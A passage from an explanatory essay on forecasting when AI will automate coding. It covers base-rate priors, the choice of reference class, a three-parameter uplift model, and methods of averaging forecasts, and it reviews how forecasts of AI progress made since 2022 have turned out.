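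A very early start date can mislead if every year counts equally, because an ancient year contained far less technological progress than a recent one. One could start the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate work since then. With *p* = 1/300, using that date instead of 1956 cuts the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, from 4.2% to 0.22%. When Davidson weights each year by economic growth, all the time before 1956 counts as only 220 modern years, and the estimate is 2.7%.

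Davidson also defines trials as percentage increases in the total amount of research, or in the compute used for the largest AI systems, instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so many such trials would occur before 2036. The estimate rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research and 15% with compute. Davidson's overall figure of 8% is a weighted average of such models, with 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible.

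A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* considers the approach useless because there was no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability for it. Davidson argues that the trials needn't be real, because the same numbers follow from spreading probability directly over the total effort AGI will require. This answers the mathematical objection, but forecasters still have to judge how hard AGI should have looked in 1956.

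Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI has come to AGI. The estimate is meant for someone isolated since 1956 who has heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI hasn't arrived. In 2021, Davidson expected this omission to make near-term estimates too high, since the best AI systems were far less capable than AGI. Today the omission probably makes those estimates too low.

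Bayes' rule shows how direct evidence can outweigh the base rate. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 would have given an 80% chance that AI could complete week-long software tasks by 2026 if AGI was going to arrive by 2036, and a 4% chance if it wasn't. Observing such AI is then 20 times as likely in the first case, so it multiplies the odds of AGI by 20 and raises the probability from 2.6% to 35%. The base rate still matters, because the same evidence raises a starting probability of 0.9% to only 16%, and one of 7.8% to 63%.

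The same method gives a low estimate for programming. With *p* = 1/50, the chance of an Automated Coder by 2036 is 8% if the effort began with the first widely used compiler in 1957, and 16% if it began with AI coding assistants in 2021. One AI Futures Project author gives 60% by January 2030. The gap reflects evidence about what AI can already do, which the formula does not include.

### The choice of reference class

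Every event belongs to many reference classes, which can have very different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Forecasters call it reference class tennis when two people keep countering each other's choice of class with a different one.

A forecast of whether AI will remove much of the need for programmers depends on which historical cases the forecaster counts. One forecaster might count COBOL, fourth-generation languages, automated software engineering tools, visual programming and no-code platforms. Promoters said that each would remove much of the need for programmers, and none did. After zero successes in five, Laplace's rule gives the next such technology a 1/7 chance, or 14%. Another forecaster might count draughts, backgammon, chess, Go and poker, all games in which computers came to outplay the best humans. After five successes in five, the same rule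 gives 6/7, or 86%.

Some of this disagreement disappears once the forecast's target is clear. The first class is mostly about whether companies still needed programmers, and the second is about what machines could do. Neither is an ideal analogue for an Automated Coder, because the older tools couldn't write whole programs from a plain description, and games have rules and a score that most software projects lack.

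Forecasters can also choose a reference class before they look up its base rate, or use several classes and report the range. Davidson combines four, arguing that several weak arguments may together narrow down the answer. This works only if the classes have different faults. If two people still disagree after these precautions, they at least know which similarity they disagree about and can look for evidence on it.

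In a 2021 essay, *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo complained that people had come to use the term for reference classes, loose analogies, trend extrapolation, deference to experts and even the dismissal of ideas that sound strange. Research by Kahneman, Tetlock and others supports forecasting from good reference classes, but not everything else that people call an outside view. The shared name makes the weaker methods seem better supported than they are. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

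One reply is that these methods all make a forecast depend less on the forecaster's own theory of the case, which people often trust too much. If people give outside views too much weight, it may be simpler to tell them so than to ban the phrase. But naming the specific method in a written forecast takes only a few words and makes the reasoning easier to check. This is useful for a model like Davidson's, which he describes as an outside view even though its most important input is a subjective judgment.

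### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for forecasting AI from earlier technologies in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations, each of which has its own speed limit. They expect the economic effects to take decades, because organizations change slowly and some of the most consequential uses are also those where safety matters most. They also argue that benchmarks overstate usefulness because they tend to leave out the parts of a job that are hard to measure.

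The evidence on human review fits this account well for companies in general, but less well for AI companies, whose engineers adopt new models quickly, have few customers to protect from an experimental tool, and can redesign their own work. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed is hard to reconcile with decades of delay there, even allowing for the wide uncertainty. A forecaster could therefore accept much of the argument about banks and hospitals and still expect an Automated Coder soon.

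Others think AI has no close analogue. AI already does some of the research that improves AI, whereas electric motors didn't design better motors. When earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work, people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do, but few such tasks would remain if AI could do nearly all of them. A company can also copy a trained model thousands of times, while each new engineer takes years to train. Davidson's search for past developments with an impact comparable to AGI's found very few, and possibly none.

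If that is right, a base rate for AI as a whole deserves little weight, but many parts of the forecast still have ordinary precedents. A data center needs a grid connection whether or not it runs AI, and a bank has to approve new software whether a person or an AI wrote it. For programming, history is much more useful for estimating how long an Automated Coder would take to come into widespread use than for estimating when one will be developed.

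## Combining the parts into one probability distribution

After studying the trend, bottlenecks, enablers and analogues, a forecaster has to turn them into probabilities. For example, three members of the AI Futures Project each published a distribution for the Automated Coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on 16 August 2026.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
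| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their medians are about two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. They used the same model, so the differences come from their inputs and their adjustments to the results.

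### A forecast from three numbers

The full model is complicated, but the authors found that a much simpler calculation gives similar dates. It extends the growth in coding uplift to the level that an Automated Coder would provide. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the calculation tracks uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI adds, and assumes that this doubles at a constant rate. If *u* is the uplift now, *U* is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide and *d* is the doubling time in months, then

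months until arrival = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a threshold of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from mid-August 2026, that puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed:

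| Change | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters least, although it sounds like the hardest input to estimate. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The current uplift matters much more, especially if it is low. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range from METR's trial, as roughly a lower bound. Lowering the uplift from 2 to 1.2 adds 12 months, and lowering it from 1.2 to 1.04 adds another 12, because each step divides the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) by five. A small trial could easily fail to distinguish 1.04 from 1.2.

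The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was ahead of Anthropic's longer trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who sense slower growth. Staff probably exaggerate their uplift, but always reporting three times the true extra speed would not change the doubling time. A bigger worry is that the two surveys may not be comparable, since the first figure is a median for people selected as heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

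A commenter on the August post questioned the link between uplift and the target. Suppose a company's engineers produce one unit of software a month without AI and 20 with it, but the AI alone produces only half a unit because it often misunderstands what to build. Coding uplift is 20, yet the company would rather lose the AI than the engineers, so it doesn't have an Automated Coder. Evidence that AI can work without engineers is therefore more relevant than evidence that it speeds them up, though it is harder to get.

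### From ranges to a distribution

So far the calculation gives a single date. To get a distribution, the forecaster puts probabilities on the inputs. Suppose there is a 25% chance that uplift is now 1.2, a 50% chance that it is 2 and a 25% chance that it is 4. Suppose also that the doubling time has a 25% chance of being 3.5 months, a 50% chance of being 5 and a 25% chance of being 8. With the threshold fixed at 20, there are nine possible waiting times, in months:

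| | Uplift 1.2 (25%) | Uplift 2 (50%) | Uplift 4 (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling in 3.5 months (25%) | 23 | 15 | 9 |
| Doubling in 5 months (50%) | 33 | 21 | 13 |
| Doubling in 8 months (25%) | 53 | 34 | 21 |

If the two inputs are independent, the central case has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and each corner has about 6%. Adding up the cases gives a 69% chance of an Automated Coder within two years and 94% within three. The median is still 21 months, but the average is 24, because the slow cases are further from the median than the fast ones.

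A simulation does the same with many more cases. A computer draws each input at random from the forecaster's ranges, calculates an arrival date and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast probability that the Automated Coder arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which it has arrived by then.

Someone still has to choose the range for each input. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates the compute needed for transformative AI, one input depends on how quickly trained judges can tell a model's writing from real text. Nobody had reliable data on this, so Epoch AI polled its own staff and chose a median of 53.1 for the input, with a 15% chance that it is below 9.84 and a 15% chance that it is above 290. Running the simulation ten thousand times would produce a smooth curve but wouldn't make these estimates more accurate.

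The inputs may also be related, and a forecaster who treats them as independent can get the median right but the tails badly wrong. If staff surveys are misleading, for example, uplift may be both lower and growing more slowly than they suggest. If low uplift always goes with slow growth and high uplift with fast growth, only three cases remain, of 9, 21 and 53 months, and the chance of waiting more than three years rises from 6% to 25%. The opposite pairing would put every case between 21 and 23 months.

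Ranges on the inputs also don't cover the possibility that the formula is wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) shows how much the choice of formula can matter. The model allows for slower growth in compute and staff and for AI's help with research. It can also assume that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. With that assumption, Kokotajlo's median was in 2029. Switching to a steady exponential, with the other inputs unchanged, moved his median to 2034.

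### Three anchors

By August the project had three ways, which it calls anchors, to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The first extrapolates coding uplift. The second extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the authors guess would correspond to an Automated Coder. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third extrapolates METR's time horizon.

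Each author runs the model separately with each anchor, then combines the three distributions in a weighted mixture. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, for example, half of the simulated futures would come from the first anchor and a quarter from each of the others. They give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of the level of uplift an Automated Coder requires and expect its growth to be closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure, but the required level is very unclear. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median for the required time horizon was three years of human work, while a reader quoted Lifland's as 125 years. Revenue is easy to observe but the least direct measure of coding ability.

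With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave nearly the same date. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident in the result. But they share more than that word suggests. An anchor determines only the capability an Automated Coder needs. The rest of the model then estimates when AI will reach it, so a mistake about the pace of progress moves all three dates together. The same person also chose the inputs for each. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. (Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing inputs for that anchor.)

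Suppose each method is typically off by 12 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the three dates is typically off by about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average is typically off by about 11 months, which is hardly better than one method alone. Methods with correlated errors also tend to agree whether or not they are right. Agreement would be a better test if different people chose the inputs for each anchor without seeing one another's answers.

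### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

A weighted mixture is one of two common ways to combine forecasts. Suppose three methods give the Automated Coder a 5%, 30% and 60% chance by some date. With equal weights, the mixture is the simple average, about 32%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) describes the simple average as the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts.

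The other way is to average the log-odds, or logits. The three forecasts have log-odds of −2.94, −0.85 and 0.41, which average −1.13. Converting that back to a probability gives 24%. With weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, averaging the probabilities would give 40% and averaging the log-odds would give 35%.

Averaging log-odds gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100% than averaging probabilities does. If the lowest forecast were 0.5% instead of 5%, the average of the probabilities would fall only from 32% to 30%, but the average of the log-odds would fall from 24% to 13%. The larger drop is reasonable if the forecaster had strong evidence against an Automated Coder, but not if the 0.5% came from a flawed model.

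*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the simple average when a forecaster has several models and thinks one of them is roughly correct. If each of the three methods above is equally likely to be the correct one, the chance of an Automated Coder is the average of 5%, 30% and 60%, or about 32%. Averaging log odds suits forecasts from people who have each weighed different evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets averaging log odds as averaging the experts' evidence.

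The two methods also respond differently to news. Suppose the forecaster gets news that is three times as likely if the Automated Coder will arrive by the date as if it won't. Averaging log-odds gives 49% whether the forecaster updates before or after averaging the three forecasts. Averaging probabilities gives 51% if the forecaster updates first and 58% if the forecaster averages first. For rival models, 58% is correct, because the news also makes the models that gave it a higher probability more credible. A forecaster who updates each model separately has to raise those models' weights too.

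Averaging log-odds one outcome at a time can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and three experts each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. A forecaster who divides the future into periods should therefore combine the whole distributions and rescale the result to 100%.

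The project's mixture of the three anchors is easy to defend because the anchors are rival assumptions about what an Automated Coder requires. Combining the three authors' forecasts is less clear-cut. Kokotajlo puts the probability by January 2030 at just under 90%, Halstead at 60% and Lifland at 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 66%, and averaging the log-odds gives about 70%. That difference is small compared with the disagreement between the forecasts, so a reader would do better to ask why the three differ.

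### Adjusting for what the model omits

The model's output is a starting point for the final forecast. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead felt this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Some of Halstead's specific concerns were reasons to expect an earlier date, such as compute estimates that nobody had updated since December, while others were reasons to expect a later one, including the possibility that AI's reliability and judgment will improve more slowly than its technical skill.

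A forecaster can check such an adjustment by working out what it implies if the model is wrong. Suppose Halstead thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is roughly right. The lower figures then imply that, if the model is wrong, the chance of an Automated Coder is 20% by 2030 (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60) and 40% by 2035 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80). Those numbers are plausible, but historical base rates can also be used to estimate them. The 8% and 16% by 2036 from Davidson's formula would justify a somewhat larger cut.

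The best argument for an adjustment is that models often fail in ways their ranges don't cover. The project's earlier model, from April 2025, didn't account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it contained a bug. Correcting such problems made the estimated date for full coding automation about three to five years later, a bigger change than the new data caused. Lifland had already put the median at 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, reasoning that the model probably contained unknown mistakes. In December 2025, Lifland moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 for similar reasons, and because useful training data might run short.

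The argument against this is that other people can't examine "too confident" as a reason. A forecaster who keeps adjusting the output until it looks right may end up with their original belief, presented as the result of a calculation. The adjustments can also all go in the same direction. Cutting 70% to 60% improves the forecast if an Automated Coder comes later than the model predicts, but makes it worse if it comes earlier. Kokotajlo made a more balanced adjustment in December 2025. He kept the median and moved probability to both ends, with a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

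AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that combining modelling with intuition is better than using intuition alone. That seems right as long as readers can see both. The project publishes the model's results alongside the adjusted forecasts, so anyone can later check whether the adjustments helped.

### Committing to a forecast and revising it

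A forecaster commits by writing the forecast down in a form that they can't quietly change. The project's forecasts from December 2025 and the plans that followed contain most of what such a record needs:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date | 30 December 2025 |
| Quantiles | Lifland: 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, 90% by 2085 |
| Reasons | A later median than the model's, because of possible mistakes and data shortages |
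| Evidence that would change the view | Kokotajlo: earlier if AI revenue at least quadruples in 2026, later if it only doubles |
| Next review | Roughly every quarter, under a plan announced in April 2026 |

The fourth entry matters because almost any news can seem to support a forecast in hindsight. Kokotajlo chose the revenue test before knowing the result. By Todd's figures, revenue then grew about eightfold on an annualized basis in 2026, so the test pointed to an earlier date.

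A reader of the December post asked whether anyone could test the forecast before an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended, and asked for small milestones with named forecasters. The three-parameter model can provide such milestones. If uplift was 2 in August 2026 and the extra speed doubles every five months, uplift should reach 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027. If careful measurements in June still show an uplift of 2, the forecaster should lengthen the doubling time then instead of waiting until May 2028.

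Forecasts also have to change as time passes without the predicted event. Epoch AI adjusted its distribution to reflect that training runs of about 10²⁵ operations had not produced transformative AI. If a year passes without an Automated Coder, the nine-month case in the table of waiting times is no longer possible. The other eight cases become slightly more likely, and the chance of arrival within the original two years falls from 69% to 67%. In its replies to readers, AI Futures Project expects its uncertainty to shrink on average as evidence comes in. But its uncertainty could grow if arrival starts to look later, because compute and staff would by then be growing more slowly, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

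The project's medians for the Automated Coder have moved as follows:

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April post gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032. In April, AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. The August revision added the uplift and revenue anchors but changed the dates less.

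The revision of 10 November was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In the project's model, AI automates coding before the rest of AI research, so the new forecast implies that an Automated Coder will probably also arrive by the end of 2027. That moves Lifland's median for the Automated Coder at least two years earlier. It also weakens the case for Lifland's past adjustments, since the old model's date of December 2028 now looks better than Lifland's 2030.

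The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, which implied a 1.7-fold speed-up that had been very unlikely under the August model. One of the new estimates uses only the simulated futures that match this speed-up, which gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Also requiring a match to a 1.2-fold speed-up in May makes the date later. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

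Keeping only the futures that match METR's estimate of 1.7 treats that rough estimate as certain. Suppose a forecaster had given a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and METR's study had a 50% chance of finding one if it was real and a 5% chance if it was not. The forecaster should then give the speed-up a probability of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.048), or 29%. The new forecast should give the matching futures 29% of the weight and the others 71%, unless the forecaster has other reasons to think the August model was wrong. The authors do have such reasons, because other evidence also influenced them and they are now looking for the model's mistakes.

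Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster growth in compute for experiments could also explain part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and a company has good reason to give researchers more compute for experiments if they become more productive. Tadepalli calculates that if compute for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress could be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that reactions to the study all went in the same direction. The project's own medians have moved earlier three times in a row since December, but three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.

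*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It argues that people should have made much of this revision months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. The August forecast used such reports, but Kokotajlo discounted the fourfold uplift reported by staff to twofold. Using the fourfold figure would have moved the simple model's date from May 2028 to September 2027.

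## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Nobody can grade a forecast of the Automated Coder yet, but since 2022 several groups have forecast test scores, company revenue and other quantities whose values are now known. Most underestimated how fast AI would improve, although some well-known predictions overestimated it.

The oldest of these records comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology, so they weren't sceptical of all new technology. The institute's *What did forecasters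 get right and wrong* adds that language models scored much higher than expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and that superforecasters underestimated AI the most.

### A survey about 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had come to the survey through AI Digest, a website about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

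| Quantity | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts' baseline is 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
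| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low by a factor of 1.9. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion, or 1.4 times as much. The forecast also implied 3.4-fold growth from the starting figure, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, again 1.4 times as much. The old starting figure and the low growth rate therefore contributed about equally to the error.

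Part of the problem with the Cybench forecasts was that the target depended on what companies would publish as well as what AI could do. Some respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", but it did. Many argued that AI was unlikely to invent new kinds of threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they overlooked that a model could also reach "high" by helping people with basic training create known threats.

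Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what they imply for the arrival of an Automated Coder, so the survey doesn't help much in choosing between early and late dates.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has answered regular surveys since the summer of 2025. The panel is meant to record what experts and the public believe about AI, and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

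Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but AI has already passed or nearly reached several of the near-term forecasts. The figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's posts, including *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review by Todd (2026), one of the panellists.

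| Quantity | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33%, just after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
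| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The programming forecast looks especially bad, because the median expert hadn't expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. With so few problems, a 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The question also resolves to the best score on any of the test's changing sets of problems, so luck can raise the answer but not lower it. (Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.) The experts were too pessimistic, but the way the question resolves exaggerates their error.

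The time-horizon forecast shows more clearly what went wrong. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would take about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. That was METR's original long-run pace, but its estimate for models released since 2023 was already about four months. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of about six. The panel seems to have estimated the trend over too long a period, a mistake Cotra also partly made in January. It's hard to be sure, because a mix of people who expected faster growth and people who expected a plateau could have produced the same median.

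These surprises changed the panel's broader views only modestly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

### What one forecaster got wrong

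Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's. In August 2025 or soon after, Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026.

Todd attributes the forecast errors to the period used to estimate the trend and the scale used to measure it. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought too much in percentage points and hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

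Scores on the FrontierMath benchmark show how much a forecast can depend on the scale used to extend a trend. The best score was 2% in late 2024 and about 41% a year later. Adding the same number of percentage points each month would have given 70% by September 2026. Extending the trend in logits would have given 91%, close to the actual 94%. But the 2% dates from just before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. Extending the trend in logits from 24% gives only 55%. Using logits would have helped, but the forecaster would still have had to decide whether to count o3's jump as part of the trend.

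By Todd's count, three of the five formal forecasts fell within Todd's intervals and the other two were much too low, though some of the five haven't resolved yet. A median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

### Mathematics

The largest errors have been in forecasts about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem as important as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000.

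OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had found the proof with his guidance. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The median date that researchers had forecast was 28 years too late.

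Forecasters with more recent evidence also missed this. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that it would happen that year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress. When he made the prediction in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". One success doesn't establish that Schmidt is a good forecaster, since many people make bold predictions.

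Todd attributes the forecast error to overrating a bottleneck. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving FrontierMath's problems, which have known answers, and having new ideas. Todd also didn't expect the benchmark to saturate so soon.

A poor analogue may have contributed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer remarks that one solved problem out of seven isn't much to go on. One solution in the 26 years since 2000 is a rate of about 4% a year, close to the 5% that forecasters gave for 2026. The match may be a coincidence, but anyone who used that rate was relying on the past pace of human mathematicians, which is weak evidence about AI.

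Some of the late dates also come from strict targets. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, but a solution counts only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result. Alpöge guided Claude, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably not count even after publication. The LEAP panel's version also counts solutions that AI "substantially" assists, and the proof easily meets that standard. The panel's experts had given such a solution a 60% chance by 2040.

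### Predictions that were too fast

The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5% by then and 80.9% by the end of the year. Respondents to the 2025 survey made a similar mistake when they forecast 88%. Some argued that scores usually rise quickly until a benchmark is saturated. But Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the forecast left little room for difficult or faulty ones.

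*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated how fast each measured quantity was moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The overall figure was about 65%, but it depended on the method of averaging. Giving each category of prediction equal weight produced 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

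By August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Progress had sped up, but this figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier one because it left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The project calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo calculated that 60% would delay it until early 2028.

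The pace differed widely between the measures behind the overall figure. By September 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, while the scenario predicted $38 billion for the leading company. AI's contribution to the speed of research was behind schedule, which the authors now attribute mainly to having overestimated it at the start. For time horizons, the pace was 1.04 when they compared it with a typical run of their model, but 0.66 when they compared it with their published curve, which contained an error. Forecasters who publish several versions of a prediction should specify in advance which one will be scored.

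Public figures have made worse predictions. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the 11 it tracks. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. Todd, by contrast, considers AI company leaders only slightly too optimistic, although what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18, up to three times as long.

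Political predictions have done worse than technical ones. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralize its AI companies by mid-2026, but Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo finds the same pattern in a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and AI agents, but also expected AI propaganda to surge and the internet to split along ideological lines. Nardo argues that forecasters did well by extending technical trends, and that politics has no comparable trend to extend.

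Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This result doesn't distinguish well between forecasters, because people who expect AI to transform the economy in 2030 and people who think it never will could both have predicted small effects by 2026.

### Does AI defeat ordinary forecasting methods?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem.

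The strongest evidence for an anomaly is that different groups have made errors in the same direction since 2022. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated progress on benchmarks. But they overestimated growth in compute and in the number of research papers, so they weren't too cautious about everything to do with AI. Their forecasts had an average logarithmic score of 0.7, compared with 2.2 for all numerical questions on Metaculus (on this version of the scale, higher is better).

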